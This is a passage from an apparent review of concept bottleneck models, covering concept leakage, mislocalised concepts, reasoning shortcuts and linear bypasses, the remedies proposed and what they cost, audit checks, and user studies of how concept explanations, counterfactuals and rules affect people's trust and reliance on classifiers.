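A true-or-false rule fares no better. Rounding turns both scores into 1, so the examples support both "leopard ⇔ spots" and "cheetah ⇔ spots", which contradict each other because no animal is both. With equal numbers of each, any rule based on "spots" can agree with the model on only half of the photographs. (DCR's embeddings can cause the same kind of contradiction.)

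### How class information gets into a score

Concept scores can carry extra information even when the encoder is trained without the class labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with handwritten digits. They removed all 4s and 5s and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. They froze the encoder and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only its two scores. The true concept values are useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

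A concept's score reveals other properties of an image because it depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", and images on the same side can lie at different distances. In this experiment, the "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied. That direction alone was enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

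Joint training adds an incentive to leak, because the encoder then also learns to help the task predictor. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by training knee X-ray models with only one of the ten clinical concepts. They compared these models with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. The table shows the typical error in the predicted grade, so lower is better:

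| Model | One concept (range over ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor with true concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, a single concept score predicted the grade almost as well as all ten together. Much of the information in that score was about the grade, even though its label might be "calcification". A counterfactual that flips the score therefore changes the model's estimate of the grade, while presenting this as a change in calcification.

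### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Leakage helps a model most when the concept list lacks something the task requires. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended on whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. They measured performance with a ranking score, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network given the true values of both concepts scored 0.875. A jointly trained CBM scored 0.999, and either of its concept outputs alone could predict the missing third concept with a score of about 0.75. The learned task predictor also made one concept look more important than it was, so even a list of weights would have misled a reader.

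The same thing happens with photographs. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared soft models, which pass concept scores or embeddings to the task predictor, with hard models, which pass only 0s and 1s. Two of their datasets, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, use parts of objects as concepts. The table shows classification accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Hard models | Soft models | Network without concepts |
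|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73 | 70–74 | 73 |
| PartImageNet | 9–10 | 71–75 | 77 |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70 | 80–83 | 89 |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a predictor trained on the concepts' true values classified about 12% of images correctly. The soft models classified more than 70% correctly, so most of their accuracy came from information that the concept names don't express. All the hard and soft models detected the concepts with at least 98% accuracy, so concept accuracy did not reveal the difference.

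This also limits how faithful a rule summary could be to the model. Suppose a true-or-false rule over these concepts is right on 12% of images and the model on 75%. When the model is right, the rule agrees with it only if the rule is also right, which happens on at most 12% of images. Even if the rule also matched the model on the 25% of images the model gets wrong, its fidelity would be at most 12% + 25% = 37%.

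### Measuring leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how much more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. For the leopards and cheetahs, the difference is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. This measure fails when the true concepts determine the class, as in the bird data, because no model can then be more accurate than that predictor.

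Concept-to-label leakage, one of the measures used by Alshami and colleagues, looks at each concept separately:

leakage of concept j = max( 0, [ I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y) ] / H(y) )

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is how much knowing the predicted value ĉⱼ or the true value cⱼ reduces it. With equal numbers of leopards and cheetahs, H(y) is 1 bit. The true value of "spots" is always 1, so knowing it does not reduce the uncertainty, while knowing the predicted value removes it entirely. The leakage is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. In the comparison above, hard models had almost no leakage by this measure, and soft models leaked most on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part.

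Researchers have to estimate these quantities from data. Using a similar measure, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of the results depends on the classifier used for the estimate.

A model can also have a low leakage score because its predictions don't depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and only 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM's score is so low because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

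Debole and colleagues measured leakage with growing subsets of concepts, starting with those least related to the class. For each subset, they compared a classifier that used the predicted concepts with one that used the true values. On the portraits, where the task was to predict gender, the standard CBM had a leakage score of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a CBM trained on LLaVA's labels scored 0.99. On the birds, the label-free CBM scored 0.01 although it predicted the concepts far worse than the standard CBM did, so low leakage doesn't mean that the concepts are right.

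### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

A concept can also have the right value for the wrong reason. In the bird data, all birds of a species share the same labels, so an encoder can recognise the species from the bird's overall appearance and then predict all its attributes, including leg colour, without using the part of the image that shows the legs.

Margeloiu and colleagues checked whether concepts match their names using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. The researchers caution that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

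Alshami and colleagues measured how much of the highlighting fell within the part the concept names. With Grad-CAM, a common method, the average was 26% to 40% for the birds, 11% to 17% for PartImageNet and 6% to 7% for Pascal-Part. Another method gave 53% to 68% for the birds, so the exact numbers mean little, but both methods gave much lower scores for the other two datasets. High scores are harder to reach for small parts, which may explain some of this gap.

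Changing the image is a more direct test. Alshami and colleagues used synthetic bird images in which one attribute replaces another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, worse than guessing, and correctly stopped detecting the old one in 50% to 61%. Similarly, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that models still predicted values for a concept after Raman and colleagues masked the part of the image that contains it.

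A counterfactual such as "with a red breast, the model would have predicted another species" may therefore hold only when the concept is changed inside the model. If the model were shown the same bird with a red breast, the encoder might not detect the change. Similarly, the global rule might list leg colour and wing pattern as separate conditions, even though the encoder derives both from the bird's overall resemblance to a species.

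### Right answers from swapped concepts

In a reasoning shortcut, a model predicts the right class from concepts it has assigned wrongly. In XOR, for example, the class is 1 when exactly one of the concepts a and b is true. Suppose a model learns from the class labels alone, and its encoder reverses both concepts. For an input with a true and b false, the encoder reports a as false and b as true. Exactly one is still true, so the predicted class is correct, as it is for the other three combinations.

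The rule for this model is the correct definition of XOR, and its accuracy is 100%. But the explanations of individual inputs are wrong. For the input above, one counterfactual is "if a had been true, the class would have been 0", although a is already true.

Tests for leakage can't detect a reversed concept, because it carries exactly as much information as the original. Alshami and colleagues also propose a purity score, which measures whether each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. A reversed concept can still get a perfect score, because the score ignores which value stands for "present". Comparing predictions with a few concept labels would reveal the reversal, but models trained without such labels are most at risk. Debole and colleagues warn that class labels alone may not stop concepts from drifting far from their intended meaning.

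### Linear layers that bypass the bottleneck

Many recent models, including the label-free CBM, use a linear layer to turn an image embedding into concept scores and another to turn those scores into classes. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that two linear layers in a row amount to one. If the image embedding is e, the concept layer is W₁ and the class layer is W₂, the output is

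W₂(W₁e) = (W₂W₁)e = We

An ordinary linear classifier without any concepts could have the same W.

Suppose the embedding consists of two numbers, u and v, and the best score for "zebra" is 3u − v. With the concepts stripes = u and hooves = v, the class layer learns

zebra = 3 × stripes − hooves

Now replace them with two meaningless strings, xqlw = 2u + v and hpfs = u + v. The class layer can learn

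zebra = 4 × xqlw − 5 × hpfs

which also equals 3u − v. Both formulas describe the model exactly and give the same answer for every image. The first looks like a sensible explanation, but its accuracy is no evidence that "stripes" means stripes, since "xqlw" works equally well.

This equivalence is exact only if there are enough different concepts to recover the whole embedding. Tapli and colleagues tested it with 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 numbers in a typical embedding from ResNet-50, the network they used. Linear CBMs sorted photographs into 100 classes with over 85% accuracy, both when the concepts were random strings and when they were terms from Roman law.

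The proposed remedy is to make the concept encoder non-linear. The choice of concepts then matters, and replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Accuracy was still near 60%, however, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. The non-linear step prevents the exact bypass, but scores for meaningless concepts still carry a lot of class information.

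### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are rarely complete, so a model without leakage has to be less accurate, and few people will use it. The leaked information should instead stay separate from the concepts. The paper calls leakage benign if each concept has its own component that a user can overwrite and the rest of the representation holds what the concept list lacks.

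To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. It sets every concept to its true value and penalises the model if it still predicts the wrong class:

added term = λ · loss( f( representation with all concepts set to their true values ), y )

The task predictor therefore has to use the concepts where they help and find the missing information elsewhere.

The main test uses the bird data with only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compares an independently trained CBM, which has little leakage, with a hybrid model that has 500 extra unnamed values beside the concepts:

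| | Independent CBM | Hybrid model with the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept ranking score | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The hybrid model also improved when users corrected its concepts. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent CBM, about the same overlap as between two independent CBMs trained from different random starts. Without the added term, the overlap was 2.0.

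This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence for counterfactuals and global rules. Looking only at the five largest weights leaves out the other 517, which together can decide a prediction even if each is small. The added term also trains the model only on true concept values, so nothing in the training ensures a sensible prediction for a counterfactual, which uses values that are false for the image.

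Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't explain more with the same incomplete list of concepts. That is fair if the user knows the explanation is partial. A counterfactual from the hybrid model should therefore read "if this concept changed and everything the concepts don't name stayed the same", and a global rule should come with its fidelity.

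The paper accepts that leakage can be dangerous when new data differ from the training data. It cites *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), an earlier paper by Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, as evidence that interventions can then become much less effective. This could happen in an embedding model because, when a radiologist sets "bone spurs" to present, the model uses a vector c⁺ that it computes from the X-ray. If the image comes from an unfamiliar scanner, c⁺ may contain values unlike those the task predictor was trained on, and correcting the concept doesn't remove them. In a standard CBM, the correction replaces the whole concept score, so nothing from the image remains in it.

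### What the remedies cost

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the task predictor receives it solves the leopard problem, because both animals then have the same value. Flipping a concept also always gives the predictor a value it was trained on, although the combination with other concepts may still be new. Rounding lowers accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, as the 9% to 10% on PartImageNet shows. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc way to create the bottleneck that standard CBMs lack. Rounding also doesn't stop all leakage, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image.

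Independent training is the easiest remedy because it needs no new architecture. It removes the training pressure to encode extra class information in the scores, but lowers accuracy when concepts are missing.

Unnamed extra concepts can restore that accuracy, but they don't reliably keep unrelated information out of the named concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one for the missing third number, it didn't consistently represent that number and sometimes contained information about the other two. Espinosa Zarlenga's added term improves how such models respond to corrections, at least in the bird experiments. But the extra values have no names, so neither a counterfactual nor a rule can express what they contribute.

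Prototypes are learned examples of a concept, meant to connect it to the right part of an image. The encoder compares the image with them, and a user can look at them to see what the encoder responds to. Sinha and Zhang list one prototype method among the remedies for poor localisation. However, someone has to inspect the prototypes for every concept, and a concept like "medium-sized" doesn't correspond to a particular patch of the image.

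Making a linear concept encoder non-linear also lowers accuracy. In experiments by Tapli and colleagues, an ordinary linear classifier reached 91.3% on the 100 classes of photographs, and their non-linear CBM reached 82.3%. Training the CBM to imitate the ordinary classifier raised its accuracy to 85.5%, but they note that the imitation could introduce leakage.

### Checks for users and auditors

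Most of these failures leave traces that an outsider can look for:

| Check | Warning sign | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Compare predicted concepts with human labels, one concept at a time | many errors, or reversed values | a labelled sample |
| Round all concept scores to 0 or 1 and rerun the task predictor | accuracy falls sharply | access to the scores |
| Train a predictor on the true concepts | the model is more accurate than this predictor | many labelled examples |
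| Cover or edit the part of the image that a concept names | the concept score stays the same | image editing |
| Retrain the model with shuffled or meaningless concepts | accuracy stays well above chance | the training data and code |

Rounding the scores is the easiest check, since it needs no new concept labels and no retraining. For the leopards and cheetahs, it would turn both scores into 1, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%. A fall in accuracy shows that true-or-false explanations leave out something the model uses. It doesn't prove leakage, because scores can also reflect real uncertainty about a concept.

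An auditor can check many concepts for localisation errors by automating the image edits, as Mollapour and colleagues did with retinal photographs. Editing other parts of the image also helps, since a score for "leg colour" shouldn't change when someone covers the tail.

Shuffling a model's concept labels tests whether the model depends on what its concepts mean. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffled the CLIP scores that serve as concept labels in the label-free CBM and found strong leakage. However, the test required switching off the model's own filter, which would have removed every shuffled concept. The filter therefore protects against completely meaningless concepts, but probably not against predictable concepts with the wrong names.

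Developers can also test a concept list before training. Tapli and colleagues use entropy to measure how evenly an image's similarity scores are spread over its 100 best-matching concepts. If the list is relevant, a few concepts should score well above the rest, which gives a low entropy. For the 100 classes of photographs, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings, close to the maximum of 4.61. The difference was much smaller for the birds, with 4.31 for relevant concepts and 4.49 for Roman law, so a single cut-off wouldn't work for every dataset.

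A user should compare the flipped score with the scores in the training data before relying on a counterfactual. If images without the concept typically score 0.2, then 0.2 is a better replacement than 0. Koh and colleagues similarly used the 5th percentile of the training scores for "false". But if every animal in the training data has spots, even the lowest scores belong to spotted animals, and there is no evidence of what the model would predict for a cat without spots.

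## Do these explanations help people judge when to trust a model?

The checks at the end of the last section require a model's scores, its training data or a labelled sample. A radiologist at work usually has only the X-ray, the predicted grade and perhaps an explanation to help her decide whether to accept the grade. Only experiments with people can show whether the explanation helps her decide well.

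### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Such experiments measure at least four different things:

- Stated trust is what people say in a questionnaire, for example how strongly they agree that a system is reliable.
- Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the model's.
- Prediction is how well a person can say what the model will answer before seeing its answer.
- Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

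Agreement is the easiest to mistake for appropriate reliance. Suppose a model grades ten X-rays as "severe" or "mild" and gets eight right. Three radiologists use it:

| Radiologist | Follows the 8 right grades | Follows the 2 wrong grades | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 100% | 80% |
| B | 8 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| C | 6 | 2 | 80% | 60% |

B and C both agree with the model 80% of the time, which is how often the model is right, but B makes no mistakes and C makes four. A study can tell them apart only if it includes cases the model gets wrong and analyzes those cases separately.

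### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested CBMs with 705 people, far more than took part in earlier studies of this kind. In the first experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items without feedback.

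Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for the emails, or "striped chest" and "white throat" for the birds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group worked alone, and the second saw the model's predicted class. The third also saw which of the six concepts the model had detected. The fourth could change those concepts and watch the model recompute its prediction.

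The model was right on eight of each person's ten items, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%. The table shows the percentage of items participants got right. Values marked "about" are calculated from the other columns.

| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76 | 73 | 74 | about 69 |
| predicted class only | 81 | 79 | 85 | about 55 |
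| class and fixed concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 | about 50 |
| class and editable concepts | 83 | 83 | 89 | 60 |

With the emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly from each other. With the birds, both concept displays were significantly better than no support and the predicted class alone was not, but the concept displays weren't significantly better than the predicted class alone. On average, then, the experiments show that help from a model is useful, but they don't show that concepts make it more useful.

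The best evidence for appropriate reliance comes from the emails the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts were right on 68% of these, compared with 55% for people who saw only the predicted class. On the emails the model got right, the overall figures imply that both groups scored about 87%. Concepts therefore seem to have helped people catch errors without making them reject correct answers more often.

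This pattern didn't hold for the birds, where people with fixed concepts followed the model more often when it was right and, if anything, also when it was wrong. None of the differences in the last column was significant. The model's mistakes came from a pool of only six emails and four photographs, so one unusually persuasive error could have shifted these results a lot.

### What did editing add?

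People were more likely to change a concept the model had got wrong than one it had got right. With the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. With the birds, they changed 33% and 5%. In both cases, they left about two-thirds or more of the wrong concepts unchanged.

About a third of the people who could edit never did so (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the birds). Leaving them out made no difference to the email results. With the birds, it raised the editing group's accuracy from 83% to 86%. The difference between that and the 79% for the predicted class alone was only barely statistically significant. Participants also did better on the birds for which they edited at least one concept (88%) than on the rest (79%).

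These gains may not come from editing. People who edit may be more careful in general, and the comparison removes the less active third from one group but keeps such people in the other. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains everything, because the same exclusion didn't help with the emails. That is reasonable, but careful people may have an advantage only when the concepts are clearly visible, as they were in the photographs. The randomised comparison avoids this problem, and its accuracy was 83% with editable concepts and 82% with fixed ones.

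Stated trust, averaged over eight questions, didn't differ significantly between the three groups with support in either experiment. When the researchers left out people who never edited, the groups differed on one question. People who edited agreed less strongly that the system "can perform the task better than a novice human user" than people who saw only the predicted class. The statement was true on these items, since the model scored 80% and unaided participants scored 76% and 73%. Seeing the model's wrong concepts may have lowered people's opinion of it more than its results justified.

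Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs help most when people find the task hard, the concepts are easy to see and users are willing to edit. The first two conditions are plausible but hard to separate, because the bird task was both less familiar than the email task and based on clearer concepts. The researchers also checked by hand that every concept was visible in the photographs they used. In the full bird dataset, a bird photographed from behind can be labelled "striped chest", so an ordinary CBM could show users more confusing displays than these participants saw.

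### Skin diagnosis and blackjack

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions. A CBM with 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", gave a second opinion on whether the condition was malignant. The CBM was right on 70% of the photographs.

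All 12 experts could edit the concepts, and seven did, in 32 of the 120 cases. In the 88 cases without edits, the experts agreed with the model 81.8% of the time. In the cases with edits, they agreed with its first answer 65.6% of the time, which Furby and colleagues note is closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. They conclude that editing helps people adjust their trust to the right level, and that people who don't edit seem to trust the model too much.

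The figures don't establish that these explanations help people judge when to trust a model. A person's rate of agreement with a model can match its accuracy whether they overrule its errors or its correct decisions, as radiologists B and C show. The experts also chose which cases to edit, and may have edited them because they already disagreed with the model. The reported margins of error treat the 120 cases as independent, although each expert contributed ten.

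The diagnoses don't suggest that experts who edited relied on the model any better. They were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for experts who didn't edit. Both groups were more accurate than the model, but every expert worked with it, so the study can't show whether it helped them.

In the second study, 104 lay people played blackjack while a model suggested moves. Its concepts described the cards, for example the player's total and the dealer's first card, and a move counted as right if it matched a strategy guide. On test data, one version of the model chose the right move 98.9% of the time and a deliberately weakened version 81.3%. The table shows the players' accuracy in per cent, for groups without the extra heat maps that some others received:

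| What players saw | Accurate model | Weakened model |
|---|---|---|
| suggested move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| move and editable concepts, players who didn't edit | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| move and editable concepts, players who edited | 83.8 | 84.3 |

Players who saw concepts did better than those who saw only the suggested move, although the difference was barely significant. Accuracy was higher with editing for the weakened model and lower with editing for the accurate one. Editing made no significant difference overall, but with 13 people in each original group, only a very large effect could have been detected.

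Players' moves matched the model's suggestions 86.7% of the time when they edited its concepts and 77.1% when they didn't. But each edit can produce a new suggestion, and Furby and colleagues counted a match with any suggestion the model had shown. Agreement with the first suggestion was almost the same, at 76.7% with editing and 77.1% without. So the higher overall agreement may only mean that players changed the concepts until the model suggested the move they wanted.

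Furby and colleagues suspect that editing made players trust the model too much. With the accurate model, though, too little reliance was probably the bigger problem. If that model was as accurate in these games as on its test data, a player who copied its every move would have been right about 99% of the time, and every group scored well below that.

The study also shows how people's interventions differ from simulated ones. When Koh and colleagues replaced wrong concept values with the true labels, the model's predictions improved. In Furby and colleagues' studies, people's edits usually made the concepts more accurate, but only the weakened blackjack model clearly benefited. One reason is that the concepts people think matter can differ from those that affect the model's prediction. Only 14 of the experts' 93 edits changed the predicted class. Another reason is that many edits weren't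 corrections. The researchers classed 45 of the 93 as experiments to see how the model would respond, or as attempts by users who weren't sure.

Bogani and colleagues add that blackjack is an unusual task for a CBM and that sliders are a confusing way to edit yes-or-no concepts. They also discuss a 2023 study by Das and colleagues, in which concept-based explanations helped people perform better in two games. The players played the final round without the explanations, so the result is about learning from a model rather than making decisions with its help.

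### How many concepts can people use?

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts because of an earlier experiment, reported in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In that experiment, 125 people recruited online looked at photographs of scenes and ticked the concepts they could see. A program used the ticks to calculate scores for four possible scenes, with formulas such as "+4.2 bed − 1.5 coffee table" for a bedroom. One group instead saw ten example photographs for each scene, without concepts.

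The researchers used only photographs for which the formulas, applied to the correct concepts, gave the same answer as the model. A person who ticked every concept correctly would therefore have predicted the model's answer every time.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the photograph that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
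| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct predictions of the model's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Guessing among four choices would give 25%, so people learned something from the concepts. But they learned almost as much from the examples, in less time. The differences in the last row are tiny compared with the standard deviation between people, which was more than 20 percentage points in every group.

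Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on what people preferred. When offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, along with how often each explanation matched the model, 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. There was no sharp drop at 32, and recognition had already fallen by ten points between 8 and 16. For people who have to check every concept, a sensible limit is probably well below 32.

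The participants had little experience with machine learning, though that shouldn't matter much for recognising objects such as a coffee table. A trained radiologist would probably recognise clinical findings better than these participants recognised objects, but would still need time to check each one. At the same time per concept, checking the 112 attributes of the standard bird model would take more than two minutes per photograph. The limit matters most for full concept lists and long rules. A counterfactual that changes one or two concepts is short even if the model has hundreds, but it doesn't show what the others contribute.

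### Predicting a model from its concepts

Some concept explanations have helped people predict a model's answers much more accurately. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), participants tried to predict a text classifier's answers. Without explanations, they got 80.8% right for beer reviews and 70.8% for news articles. When the researchers' own method highlighted concepts in the text, these figures rose to 98.3% and 86.7%. Three other concept-based methods also helped, but less.

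This was an easy test because the highlights explained the same answer that people had to work out. A highlighted phrase can reveal an answer without showing people how the model would treat the next text. People's confidence also hardly changed, falling slightly for the beer reviews and rising slightly for the news. Sun and colleagues nevertheless write that their explanations increase trust in the model's predictions.

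Ratings are even weaker evidence of understanding. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) asked 39 volunteers whether the concepts in an explanation were visible, whether they described the image faithfully and whether there was a causal link between the explanation and the prediction. People can judge the first two by looking at the image. The third depends on what happens inside the model, so a high rating on it shows only that people found the explanation convincing.

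### Counterfactuals that a system proposes

None of these studies showed people a rule summary or a counterfactual that the system had found. Ramaswamy and colleagues' formulas describe whole classes, but as lists of weights rather than rules. People who edit concepts themselves have to guess which one to try, so a counterfactual proposed by the system might reveal a dependence they wouldn't have thought to test.

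There is little evidence on proposed counterfactuals, and most of it comes from systems without a concept encoder. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to predict the decisions of an app that classified people as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had eaten. For the first 40 cases, participants made a prediction and then saw the app's decision. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group also saw a reason, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group saw only the decision. Everyone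 then predicted the app's decisions for 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| counterfactuals | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| reasons | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People made significantly better predictions with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but they gained fewer than two correct answers in every 40. Their predictions were not significantly better with counterfactuals than with reasons. They were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with reasons and trusted the app more, so the wording affected how they felt much more than what they could predict.

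Between the first and second set of cases, people improved on the two features with only two values, gender and a full or empty stomach, but not on the three numerical features. The improvement was similar in all three groups, so the simplicity of the features seems to have helped rather than the explanations. The result is still encouraging for concept-based models, because yes-or-no concepts also have only two values.

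Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, followed this up with four experiments. They used the alcohol app and a second app with the same underlying logic but unfamiliar content about the safety of chemicals. In the first experiment, 177 participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than reasons but predicted the apps' decisions equally well with both. They got 66% right for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing.

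In the second experiment, 173 people decided for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time counterfactuals led to more accurate decisions than reasons did, where an accurate decision was one that matched the app's. Counterfactuals did clearly better on eight of the 16 cases and reasons on six. Counterfactuals helped when the true outcome was good, and reasons helped when it was bad. Celar and Byrne suggest that people remember whichever explanation mentions the danger. For a safe driver, that is the counterfactual, "You would have been over the limit on an empty stomach." For an unsafe driver, it is the reason, "You are over the limit because you drank on an empty stomach." If the same holds in medicine, a counterfactual that names the finding that would turn a "mild" grade into "severe" could be more useful than one that names the finding that would turn "severe"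 into "mild".

In the last two experiments, the apps were always wrong. People found the explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, and their answers matched the apps' wrong answers less often for alcohol. This suggests that people notice a bad explanation when they know the subject, and that the wording does little to protect them when they don't. For example, a patient probably couldn't spot a faulty counterfactual that a radiologist could recognize from her training. Real models are wrong only some of the time, which makes their errors harder to notice.

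### Ranges instead of single values

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, compared counterfactuals that give a single alternative with ones that give a range of values. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. Participants saw either no explanation, importance scores for the features, single-value counterfactuals or ranges. The study had three stages, which keep several of the outcomes apart:

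| Task | Single values compared with no explanation | Ranges compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| estimate the true price with the AI's prediction visible | no significant difference | smaller errors |
| predict the AI's price for new houses | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| choose between one's own estimate and the AI's | no significant difference | chose the AI more often |

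Röber and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the types of explanation in how well people estimated prices. Ranges beat no explanation, and single values narrowly failed to. This doesn't show that ranges are better than single values, although Röber and colleagues write that their results show the superiority of ranges.

The study also shows that people can use an AI more without understanding it better. Participants who saw ranges chose the AI more often but were no better at predicting its output. Choosing the AI was still a good decision on average in this task, because people made larger errors when they relied on themselves. The ranges no longer increased reliance when the researchers hid three of a house's ten features, and people in every group then chose the AI more than half the time.

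A yes-or-no concept has no range, so the closest equivalent is a counterfactual that covers several combinations of concepts, such as "the grade would have been mild with a normal joint space and no calcification, with or without bone spurs". Methods for generating such statements exist, but the house price study doesn't show whether people would understand them.

### Do people want the explanations that help them?

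*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists an experiment that compared counterfactual explanations with concept-based ones. People understood the model as well with counterfactuals as with a simple baseline explanation, but less well with concepts. Explanations built from named concepts are therefore not necessarily easier to use, though the experiment didn't test counterfactuals made of concepts.

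In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated counterfactuals on several qualities. Feasibility and trust were the best predictors of their overall satisfaction. Feasibility, meaning that a person could make the suggested change, matters for advice but does not show whether the model is right.

The timing of an explanation can also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons to doubt the AI's answer. Showing them only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. Showing them all the time helped less, and in one setting it made highly trusting users less accurate than they were with no counter-explanations. A concept-based model could use counterfactuals in a similar way, although they are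 not the same as counter-explanations. When a user is about to accept a grade without much thought, the system could show that the grade depends entirely on one finding and prompt her to check it. None of the CBM studies above tested this.

### Rule summaries

People can work with rules that are short and use familiar terms. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rules about which foods or medicines suit various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, and say whether a change in the alien's situation would make a difference. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often terms appeared, and the number of newly defined terms.

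New terms affected people's performance more than repeated ones, in all tasks and for both foods and medicines. A radiologist already knows the term "bone spurs", so a rule that uses it should be fairly easy for them to read. A patient may have to learn the term first, and a rule built from unnamed concepts such as P₀ and P₁ would be hard for anyone. These experiments used rules that were correct by design, so they show how well people can apply a rule but not whether the rule helps them notice that a model is wrong.

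Rules may also be a poor substitute for counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which people were slower and less accurate at judging whether a change would alter a recommendation than at working out the recommendation itself. A reader can in principle derive any counterfactual from an exact rule, but these results suggest that many readers would benefit if the system did it for them.

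Rules can make people feel that they understand a model without helping them judge when to trust it. In another experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people using a simulated app for insulin doses saw rules that contrasted its advice with an alternative. They had a stronger sense of understanding the app than a control group did, but were no better at predicting its output and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports more generally that explanations based on rules or examples often make people rely on an AI more, including when it is wrong.

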